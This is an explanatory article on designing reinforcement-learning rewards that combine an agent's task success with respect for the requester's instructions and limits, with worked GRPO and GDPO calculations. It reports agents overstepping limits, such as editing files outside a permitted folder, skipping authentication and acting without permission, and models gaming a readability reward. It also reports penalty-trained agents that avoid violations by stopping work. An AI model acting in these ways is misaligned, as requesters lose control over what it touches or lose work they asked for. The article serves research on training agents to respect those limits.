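# Combining intent adherence and task success in one reinforcement learning reward

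## Task success, the requester's limits and how a model is trained on both

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that use tools to edit files, run commands, send messages or move money. Someone who gives an agent a task usually also has instructions about how to do it and limits on what the agent may touch. The algorithm uses a single number per attempt, so the developer has to decide how to combine a score for finishing the task with a score for respecting those instructions and limits.

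### What a reward for results leaves out

Suppose a requester asks a coding agent to fix a bug and forbids it to edit files outside one folder. A common reward for such work is 1 if the project's tests pass once the agent has finished and 0 if they do not. The test results depend only on the final code, so a repair that rewrites a shared library outside the folder gets the same reward as one that stays inside it, if both pass the tests. The reward also does not reflect whether the agent followed an instruction to ask before deploying, because the deployed service runs equally well with or without approval.

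*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a paper on agents that place phone calls and handle support tickets, calls limits of this kind "outcome-neutral", meaning that breaking them does not change how the result is scored, though it can make success more likely. An agent that skips a bank's authentication step often finishes sooner, and a coding agent that treats the whole repository as open has more ways to make a test pass. When breaking a limit helps, training on results alone reinforces breaking it. In the paper's simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained this way learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that training only for success reduced adherence to users' preferences.

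Agents can complete a task while breaking the requester's rules or missing instructions, and a success rate alone doesn't show how often this happens. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The share of rule-breaking successes rose from 11% in the lightest scenarios to 45% in the hard ones. In coding, *ANCHOR* (2026) pairs repository tasks with a checklist of instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Cline, completed 43.6% of the tasks and satisfied the whole checklist on 19.0%, so on at least 24.6% of tasks it delivered working code but missed at least one instruction.

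The gap depends on what the success check covers. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used a simulated airline service desk where the check compares the final database with the expected one. A forbidden change to the database often makes the task fail too, and in two sets of runs only 1 of 152 and 10 of 189 successes contained a violation. In AgentDojo, a suite of tool-use tasks that includes banking, 71 of 570 successful training attempts contained one. So a second score adds little where the success check already catches the forbidden act. It adds more for the folder limit, because an ordinary test suite doesn't fail when the agent edits a file outside the folder.

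### Two scores for one attempt

The task reward, *u*, is the score for finishing the task. In the coding case, *u* is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The intent term, *c*, is the score for respecting the requester's instructions and limits. It is 1 if the agent kept every limit and 0 if it broke any. The violation rate is the share of attempts in which the agent broke a limit, which equals the average of 1 − *c*.

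The source of *c* depends on the limit. A program can answer the folder question by comparing the repository before and after. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to flag files that an agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. On its file-management tasks, the open-source agent OpenHands changed unrelated files in 2% of cases with GPT-5 and in 21.5% with the smaller Qwen-Coder-30B. For limits that cannot be checked cleanly from the files, such as a ban on needless changes to the system's configuration, Do and colleagues have a language model judge the agent's logs. A simulated user can also supply *c*. Sun and colleagues gave theirs 20 possible preferences about how the agent should ask questions. Simple counting or text rules score six of them, and the simulated user judges the other fourteen.

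Deciding which limits *c* should cover is hard because a requester does not always state them. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 office scenarios in which the agent cannot fully meet the goal without breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacks one of two signatures. Nobody is available to approve anything, so the agent can comply only by stopping short and reporting. Twelve open models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. Adding instructions to keep going until the work was done, with automatic reminders, raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%. Under that pressure, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance explains very few of them. The study varied prompts, not rewards,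 so it does not measure the effect of training, but it suggests that an intent term which checks only the limits in the prompt would miss the ones that agents break most.

Scoring intent adherence and task success separately before combining them makes it possible to tell an honest failure from a success that broke the requester's limits, which a single blended score cannot do. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar separation, with one score for how well an agent carried out each step and another for whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full marks on the first score and fails the second. The step score measures quality of execution more than obedience, but the reason for separating the scores also applies here.

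High compliance alone is also a poor sign of usefulness, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, models avoided every forbidden action on 91.2% of the tasks that contained one but fully completed only 66.8% of those tasks. The most compliant model ranked 14th overall.

### From scores to a changed model

Most current methods for training language models on such scores belong to the policy-gradient family. A policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions: given a prompt *s*, it assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each possible attempt *a*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the update to a product of two things:

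$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Moving them in the direction of the gradient on the right makes attempt *a* more likely. *A* is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than some comparison. The update makes the attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. If *A* is zero, the attempt changes nothing. The comparison matters because a score of 0.6 is high on a task where the model averages 0.2 but low on one where it averages 0.9.

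Older methods train a second large model to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it and compares attempts with each other. The training program takes one prompt and samples a group of *G* attempts from the current model (64 per question in DeepSeekMath). It scores each one, which gives rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Then it normalizes them, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

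$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Finally, it updates the model with these advantages, using two limits to keep the change small. Clipping stops a positive advantage from making an attempt more likely once its probability has risen by a set proportion, and does the reverse for a negative advantage. A penalty also discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy. When the score arrives only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update encourages or discourages a careful diagnosis and a forbidden edit in the same attempt equally.

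The table shows how this works for four attempts at the bug fix. The reward is the task reward alone, and the intent term is included only for information.

| Attempt | What the agent did | *u* | *c* | Advantage from *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired the bug inside the folder | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Repaired it by also editing a file outside | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | Worked inside the folder, tests failed | 0 | 1 | −1 |
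| 4 | Stopped without changing anything | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two failures get −1. (Some software uses *G* − 1 instead of *G* in the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 but makes no material difference.) Attempt 2 gets as much reinforcement as attempt 1 despite breaking the limit. Attempt 3 kept the limit but failed the task, so training discourages it as strongly as the attempt in which the agent gave up.

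If attempt 1 also fails, only attempt 2, which broke the rules, passes. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so attempt 2 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A lone success is reinforced more strongly than one of several, regardless of how it was achieved. Lambert notes that some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

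If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and Shi use the example of four failed attempts at one bug fix to argue for a second score, because attempts that tie on the tests can still differ in whether the agent ran a destructive command or edited the test files. The second score has to be combined with the task reward. When Li and Shi trained on a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, since the easiest way to avoid a forbidden action is to take no action.

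### Three strategies for one coding agent

To compare reward designs, suppose the coding agent has three strategies for the bug fix. "Stay inside" means working only within the permitted folder, with an occasional slip. "Range freely" means editing whatever seems useful. "Stop" means leaving the code alone and handing the task back. The percentages below are illustrative, not measured. The last two columns follow *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies and classifies each run as successful, safe but incomplete, or unsafe. It counts a run as successful only if the agent also kept every safety limit, which corresponds to the "Does both" column.

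| Strategy | Succeeds | Keeps the limit | Does both | Keeps the limit, task unfinished | Breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Range freely | 80% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Stop | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Stay inside, hard tasks | 4% | 95% | 3.8% | 91.2% | 5% |
| Range freely, hard tasks | 30% | 40% | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Stop, hard tasks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

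For Stay inside, the joint figure is 50% × 95%, because leaving the folder by mistake doesn't change the chance of success. For Range freely, it is 25%, lower than the 32% that 80% × 40% would give, because attempts that leave the folder succeed more often. Of every 100 attempts, 60 leave the folder and 55 of those succeed, while 40 stay inside and 25 of those succeed.

With the task reward alone, the average reward is 0.5 for Stay inside, 0.8 for Range freely and 0 for Stop. If the model starts out using each a third of the time, its overall success rate is 43.3%. Before any division, Stay inside is 6.7 percentage points above this baseline and Range freely is 36.7 above it. Both become more common at first, at the expense of Stop. But as Range freely spreads, the baseline rises, and once it passes 50% the updates begin to suppress Stay inside too. This happens even if nobody wants the limit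 broken. With the intent term alone, the average rewards are 0.95, 0.4 and 1, and the model drifts towards Stop.

The problem is worse on hard tasks, where most groups of four attempts contain at most one success. A lone success probably comes from Range freely, which succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 4% for the alternative. Range freely also succeeds within the limit slightly more often here, 5% of the time compared with 3.8%, although it still breaks the limit in 60% of attempts.

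### The trade-off curve

The model's options can be plotted as a curve, with the violation rate on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. Stop is at the origin, Stay inside is at 5% violations and 50% success, and Range freely is at 60% violations and 80% success. A model can reach the points between these by switching between strategies. For example, using Stay inside half the time and Range freely the other half gives 32.5% violations and 65% success.

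The slope of the curve shows how much success the model gives up for each point of violations it avoids. Moving from Stop to Stay inside adds 50 points of success and 5 points of violations, a ratio of 10 to 1. Moving from Stay inside to Range freely adds another 30 points of success but 55 points of violations, a ratio of about 0.55 to 1. Most requesters would accept the first move, and many would refuse the second. On hard tasks the two slopes are 0.8 and about 0.47, so the first move loses nearly all of its advantage. The height of the curve counts every success, including the 55 in 100 that Range freely obtains by breaking the limit.

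A curve of this kind describes one model at one stage of training. A more capable model may have a better curve, and *ANCHOR* offers some support for that. Task completion and instruction compliance rose together across the models and coding tools it tested, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on its main set of tasks. Developers still have to choose where on the curve a better model should settle, and they do this through the design of the reward.

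Additive weighting sets the reward to *u* + *w*·*c*, the task score plus the intent score multiplied by a fixed weight *w*. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general practice as summing the scores before GRPO normalizes them, and proposes normalizing each score separately. A gate gives one reward only if another score reaches a cutoff, so an agent that passes the test suite gets no reward unless it kept the limits. A product reward is the graded version of a gate and multiplies the two scores. Constrained optimization maximizes the task reward while keeping the violation rate under a stated ceiling. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to GRPO with a penalty per violation, the multiplier λ, which rises while violations exceed the ceiling and falls when they drop below it.

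## Adding the two signals with a fixed weight

With additive weighting, an attempt at the bug fix can earn four different rewards. A success inside the folder earns 1 + *w*, a success that also changed a file outside earns 1, a failure inside the folder earns *w*, and a failure that broke the limit earns 0. For a strategy with success rate *S* and violation rate *V*, the average reward is

$$S + w(1 - V) \;=\; w + S - wV$$

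The constant term *w* is the same for every strategy, so it doesn't affect how they rank. In the remaining terms, *S* − *wV*, each violation cancels out *w* successes. A change in strategy that adds one violation per hundred attempts raises the average reward if it also adds more than *w* successes per hundred, and lowers it if it adds fewer.

### The range of weights that works

On ordinary tasks, Stay inside earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.95*w* and Range freely earns 0.8 + 0.4*w*. Stay inside earns more once 0.55*w* exceeds 0.3, at weights above 0.545. Stop averages *w* and overtakes Stay inside only above a weight of 10. On hard tasks, Stay inside averages 0.04 + 0.95*w*. It overtakes Range freely at a weight of 0.473, but Stop overtakes it once 0.05*w* exceeds 0.04, at a weight of 0.8. So Stay inside earns the highest average reward on both kinds of task only if the weight is between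 0.545 and 0.8.

| Weight | Stay inside | Range freely | Stop | Stay inside, hard | Range freely, hard | Stop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.785 | 0.920 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 1.165 | 1.080 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.700 |
| 1.0 | 1.450 | 1.200 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.700 | 1.000 |

At a weight of 0.7, Stay inside beats Stop on hard tasks by 0.005, which is too small a lead to show up reliably in groups of a few dozen attempts. In general, trying beats stopping if the chance of success is greater than *w* times the chance of a slip. With a weight of 1 and a 5% slip rate, the agent gets more reward by handing back any task that it would solve less than 5% of the time. Some requesters would accept that. But a developer has to set *w* without knowing these percentages, which shift as the model learns. If Stay inside solved 2% of the hard tasks instead of 4%,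 Stop would score higher on them at any weight above 0.4, and no single weight would give the wanted behaviour on both kinds of task.

The weight also affects how individual attempts rank. At any weight below 1, which includes the whole working range, a success that broke the limit scores higher than an honest failure. The earlier group of four contained a clean repair, a repair with an outside edit, an honest failure and an agent that stopped. With a weight of 0.7 they earn 1.7, 1, 0.7 and 0.7, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.65, −0.06, −0.80 and −0.80. The repair with an outside edit is now roughly neutral, where the task reward alone gave it +1. But if the first attempt also fails, that repair scores 1 and the other three attempts score 0.7. Its advantage is then +1.73, the same as with no intent term, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Lone successes are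 typical of hard tasks, so the averages in the table are only a rough guide to what GRPO reinforces there.

How much a signal contributes to the reward depends on both its weight and the size of the score it multiplies. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) uses weights of 0.2 for correct format and 0.8 for accuracy to train an agent that operates graphical interfaces. The accuracy score is the sum of three marks, so a fully correct action can earn 2.4 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, a ratio of 12 to 1, even though the ratio of the weights is 4 to 1.

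### Corners and jumps

Points with the same value of *S* − *wV* lie on a straight line with slope *w*, and maximizing the reward means finding the highest such line that still touches the trade-off curve. Because the curve in the example consists of straight edges, the line touches it at a corner. Stay inside is the best strategy on ordinary tasks for every weight between 0.545 and 10, so raising the weight from 1 to 4 doesn't change the best strategy, while lowering it from 0.55 to 0.54 raises the violation rate from 5% to 60%. If a requester would tolerate 20% violations, using Range freely 27% of the time and Stay inside otherwise would give 58% success, but no weight makes this mixture the only best choice. At exactly 30/55, where the best strategy switches, it ties with every other mixture of the two strategies.

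Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, study decision problems with finitely many situations and actions. They prove that the achievable combinations of average scores form a flat-sided convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that almost every choice of weights lands on one of these corners. Even a weight that makes every point on an edge equally good doesn't help much, because the algorithm may return any of those points. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that, for the same reason, a developer who knew the ideal penalty for a given violation ceiling could not just fix the weight at that value and expect training to end at the ceiling.

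Lu, Herman and Yu smooth the jump by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which favours spreading probability over several actions. GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference copy has a similar effect. In the idealized case where the penalty applies directly to the choice of strategy, the best policy multiplies each strategy's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the strategies start with equal shares and β = 0.05, Range freely gets 62% of the attempts at a weight of 0.5 and 35% at a weight of 0.6. The switch is gradual, but a developer still has to find by trial the weights at which it happens.

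Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against fixed penalties for firm requirements, show how awkward it can be to search for the right coefficient. They trained a small classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found the target. In another example, finding a coefficient that removed half of a network's parameters took seven full training runs. Neither case involves reinforcement learning, but the difficulty carries over, because the developer wants to reach a particular level and the coefficient only sets how much one objective counts against the other.

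Changing the weights can also make little difference in language-model training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, adding scores for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Average accuracy was 83.2% with a weight of 0.5 on accuracy, 83.2% with equal weights, and 83.7% with a weight of only 0.25 on accuracy. This could happen because wide ranges of weights lead to the same corner, or because the objectives barely conflict. The paper's method, which adjusts the reward during training, beat the fixed weights on all three scores in the accuracy-focused setting but lowered accuracy slightly in the balanced one. Models also learn some objectives sooner than others, which *SAW* (2026) gives as another reason to vary the weights.

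### Curves that bend inward

Some strategies can never win under a weighted sum. Suppose the agent could also open one outside file when it is stuck, with 60% success and 30% violations on ordinary tasks. This strategy beats Stay inside only if the weight is below 0.4, and beats Range freely only if the weight is above 0.667. No weight satisfies both conditions. The new strategy lies below the straight line between Stay inside and Range freely, which passes through 63.6% success at 30% violations.

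Skipping the dent doesn't worsen average results, because a mixture of the two corner strategies does better at the same violation rate. But with a mixture, whether the agent respects the folder on a given job is random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that this kind of randomization is hard to defend where people expect accountability and reproducible behaviour. A requester could reasonably prefer an agent that makes one predictable kind of exception.

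Researchers differ on how serious this limit is. Lu, Wang and colleagues treat it as a central defect of fixed weights, whereas Lu, Herman and Yu prove that the set of achievable averages has no dents once policies may randomize. The two positions are compatible because the proof covers all possible randomized policies in a finite problem, while a training run explores only what one network reaches by small changes to its parameters. In an example without randomization from Ramirez and colleagues, the goal is to minimize cos *x* while keeping sin *x* below a ceiling, for *x* between 0 and π/2. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the answer is always π/2, which breaks the ceiling. With a coefficient above 1, it is always 0, which stays further below the ceiling than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same gap in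 Q-learning, which normally settles on one action per situation. Training with 11 weight settings still missed solutions in the dents. Language models can mix strategies because they sample their outputs, so the jumps between corners are probably the greater practical problem for them.

### A sum of three rewards in practice

Sun and colleagues tested addition on agents that work with a user. Their method, PPP (for productivity, proactivity and personalization), adds three rewards without further weights, so the sizes of the bonuses and penalties act as the weights:

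- The productivity reward is the task reward, for example for a correct answer.
- The proactivity reward adds 0.05 if the user can answer all the agent's questions easily. It subtracts 0.1 for each question that the user cannot answer from what they know, and 0.5 for each one that would require work such as reading the code.
- The personalization reward adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference about questions. The penalty for a breach depends on the preference. A question that is too long for a user who likes short ones costs 0.1, a question without options for a user who only picks from a list costs 0.5, and any question to a user who wants none costs 1.

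GPT-5-Nano simulated the user and had a full description of each task, while the agent usually saw only a vague version (for coding tasks, about 11 words instead of 194). The base model was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, trained for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO and eight attempts per group. One task was localization on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where the agent names the functions that need changing. F1 combines the share of named functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that the agent named. Proactivity in the table is the share of sessions that demand little effort from the user. Among sessions where the agent asked at least one question, personalization is the share in which it followed the user's preference.

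| Rewards used in training | Localization F1 | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| Task and personalization | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Task and proactivity | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |

Training on the task alone raised F1 by 18.18 points and cut personalization by 11.64. The full sum raised F1 by half a point less, but it raised personalization by 20.19 points over the base model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions, the full sum scored slightly higher than task-only training (26.63 against 25.45), although with 100 test questions the difference could be noise. The two intent rewards compete with each other more than either competes with the task. Removing the proactivity reward raises personalization to 94.21, and removing the personalization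 reward raises proactivity to 87.15. Without the personalization reward, compliance with one preference that never appeared in training (questions formatted as JSON) fell from about 100% to about 30%.

The benefits only partly carried over to complete bug fixes. The success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague prompts but fell from 55.8% to about 53% with the original detailed prompts. In a study with 33 programmers, participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the base model and 3.79 for GPT-5. Some complained that it asked too many questions or that its questions were too general.

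Task success fell only slightly, partly because most of these preferences concern how to phrase or time a question, and an agent can usually obey them and still find the bug. A limit like the folder rule removes some ways of succeeding. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, found a harsher trade-off when they penalized every action that involved the user, in tasks where user feedback helps the agent reach the answer. None of the three penalty weights they tested improved both task performance and user effort, because larger penalties reduced effort partly by suppressing useful exploration. They then dropped this penalty and taught the model planning habits from examples, with narrower penalties for patterns such as two user requests in a row. Changing a weight can favor one goal over the other, but improving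 both requires some other change.

### What clipping does to the sum

Sun and colleagues also clip each attempt's total to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect, calculated from their reward sizes with a task reward of 1 or 0. All questions are assumed to be easy to answer unless stated otherwise.

| Conduct | Task solved: sum | After clipping | Task failed: sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
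| Preference kept | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One question too long | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| One question that means work for the user | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Asked a user who wants no questions | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |

Clipping removes the bonuses from successful attempts but leaves their penalties. Failed attempts keep their bonuses but lose any penalty that would take them below zero, so a failure with one overlong question scores the same as a failure that repeatedly questioned a user who wanted no questions. When the penalty is 1, the clipped sum behaves much like a gate, because a success that breaks the preference earns only 0.05, less than a failure that respects it. When the penalty is 0.1, such a success keeps nearly all its reward. PPP's results are therefore evidence for a hybrid of addition and gating, not for plain addition.

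The published formula clips only the attempt's own reward and computes the group's mean and standard deviation from the unclipped sums. If the four failures in the table formed a group, the formula as written would give the considerate one an advantage of +1.08 and the other three +0.83, so the update would make all four more likely. Clipping every reward before computing the mean and standard deviation gives +1.73 for the considerate one and −0.58 for the others. The formula may simplify what the training code does, but anyone who copies the method should clip first.

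### The case for addition

Even Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed penalty is often the practical choice, because it produces one number that existing training code can maximize and often needs only moderate tuning. They also consider it more natural for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, which describes most of what PPP trains. They object to using it for firm requirements. A developer can relax a ban on leaving the folder by lowering *w*, and the change looks like routine tuning. More elaborate formulas can also cause problems. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several nonlinear ways to combine objectives in PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and one of them made the updates noisier than clipping could control.

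Adding the two signals also helps when every attempt fails and the task reward alone gives the agent nothing to learn from. If three failed attempts stayed inside the folder and one left it, the three get +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Under a gate, all four would get zero. In PPP's coefficient test, penalties cut the average number of questions from 4.65 to 0.81 and raised the share of good ones from 51% to 90%. With the small bonuses as well, the agent averaged 1.10 questions, 93% of them good.

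The intent term can give partial credit when a request contains several constraints. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, trained models on instructions with up to five constraints and used the average of the constraint scores as the reward. For constraints that need judgment, such as imitating an author's style, the score was an estimated probability of compliance. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 61.7 to 71.7, while its average on reasoning tests stayed at 52.0. Replacing the probabilities with 0 or 1 lowered the IFEval score to 69.9. Training on all the constraints at once, instead of starting with fewer, lowered it to 67.7, and the model earned rewards less often.

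Averaging does reduce the penalty for breaking each limit. If the folder rule were one of ten limits and the agent always kept the other nine, leaving the folder would lower the reward by only *w*/10, and the range of weights that works in the example would move from 0.545–0.8 to 5.45–8. A developer who switches to an average has to raise the weight to match, or give the most important limits larger penalties of their own, as PPP does when it penalizes an unwanted question ten times as much as a wordy one.

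## Putting rewards of different scale on a common footing

A weight of 0.7 on the intent term sets the price of a violation at 0.7 successes. It doesn't set how much the intent term contributes to an update, because GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation in the group. Splitting the advantage into two parts shows the difference:

$$A \;=\; \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma}\,z_u \;+\; \frac{w\,\sigma_c}{\sigma}\,z_c$$

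Here σ_u and σ_c are the within-group standard deviations of the task reward and the intent term, and σ is that of their weighted sum. The attempt's two scores, normalized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the group, are *z*_u and *z*_c. A term's influence is therefore its weight times its standard deviation, divided by σ.

### The weight that acts

Suppose that one of eight attempts at a hard bug fix succeeds, by editing a file outside the folder, and that four of the seven failures stay inside. The task reward then has a standard deviation of 0.33 and the intent term has one of 0.5. If the task reward has a weight of 1 and the intent term a weight of 0.7, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.38. Dividing each term's weighted standard deviation by 0.38 gives an influence of 0.87 for the task reward and 0.92 for the intent term, so the intent term has slightly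 more influence despite its smaller weight. If four of the eight attempts had succeeded, both terms would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their influences would match the 1 to 0.7 ratio of their weights.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correlation between a single reward and the advantage equals the ratio of standard deviations plus a term for the reward's covariance with the others. In the group of eight, this term is negative because the only success broke the limit, which lowers the correlations to 0.52 for the task reward and 0.59 for the intent term.

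The imbalance can be much worse when the scores come from unrelated measures. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, scoring them on accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in English, which scored as readable because it contains no difficult Japanese words. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training.

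MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, so uncorrelated rewards have equal influence. This reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. On the Japanese task, the MO-GRPO model beat the untrained model in 68.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, while the GRPO model did so in 35.6%. But adding a penalty for non-Chinese text to GRPO, without changing the normalization, also reduced its share of non-Chinese outputs, to 1.2%. Normalizing with fixed means and standard deviations measured in advance worked nearly as well as using each group's own, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than exactly how it is obtained.

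When two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can keep both from improving much. In a test that paired a reward model favouring long answers with a reward for meeting a target length, MO-GRPO left both scores close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result, but it would not suit a developer who cared more about one of the rewards.

### Different outcomes, same advantage

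Another criticism of summing first, from Liu and colleagues, is that GRPO can then give identical advantages to groups with different results. In their example, each of two attempts gets two scores of 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. They calculate the standard deviation with *G* − 1 in the denominator.

| Totals of the two attempts | Rewards summed first | Rewards normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
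| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

When every other attempt in the group fails and breaks the limit, GRPO reinforces a success within the limit no more strongly than an attempt that only succeeds or only stays within the limit. GRPO can also give different outcomes in the same group the same advantage. At a weight of 1, for example, a failure that stayed within the limit and a success that broke it both total 1, so they get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this applies to graded scores too: if the other attempts stay the same, every combination of scores with the same total receives the same advantage.

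Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps. The training program normalizes each reward *r*ₖ separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them, and finally normalizes these sums over the whole batch of prompts:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}, \qquad A_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}$$

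With equal weights, the first two steps are the same as MO-GRPO's. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

GDPO doesn't separate every tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three attempts earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, so all three total 1. With equal weights, each attempt's two normalized scores are exact opposites and still add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages here.

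For the coding agent, separate normalization can help or hurt. The table compares two groups in which the only success is an outside edit, with a weight of 0.7 and before the batch step.

| Group | Attempt | Summed first | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attempts | Success, outside edit | +1.73 | +0.52 |
| Four attempts | Three failures inside the folder | −0.58 | −0.17 |
| Eight attempts | Success, outside edit | +1.38 | +1.95 |
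| Eight attempts | Four failures inside the folder | +0.59 | +0.32 |
| Eight attempts | Three failures outside the folder | −1.25 | −1.08 |

In the group of four, the two scores are exactly opposite, and the violation cancels 70% of the credit for the success. GRPO removes this effect when it rescales the remaining difference to full size. In the group of eight, success is rarer than compliance and has a smaller standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each success more weight. A violation then offsets 0.7 × 0.33/0.5 = 0.46 successes, down from 0.7. This is just below 0.473, the weight at which Stay inside overtakes Range freely on hard tasks.

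Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Under idealized assumptions, GDPO effectively weights each raw score by *w*/σ on each prompt, where σ is that score's standard deviation in the group. Summing the scores before normalizing them leaves the written weights on the raw scores unchanged. A written weight can therefore set either the penalty for a violation or the score's share of the update, but it sets both only when the two scores vary equally. Dividing by σ also disturbs the adjustable multipliers of constrained optimization.

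### Results on tool calling

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its parameters. The model received a format reward of 0 or 1 for the structure of its answer, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 for the function's name, the parameter names and the parameters' contents. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per prompt, and averaged five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL-v3).

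| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

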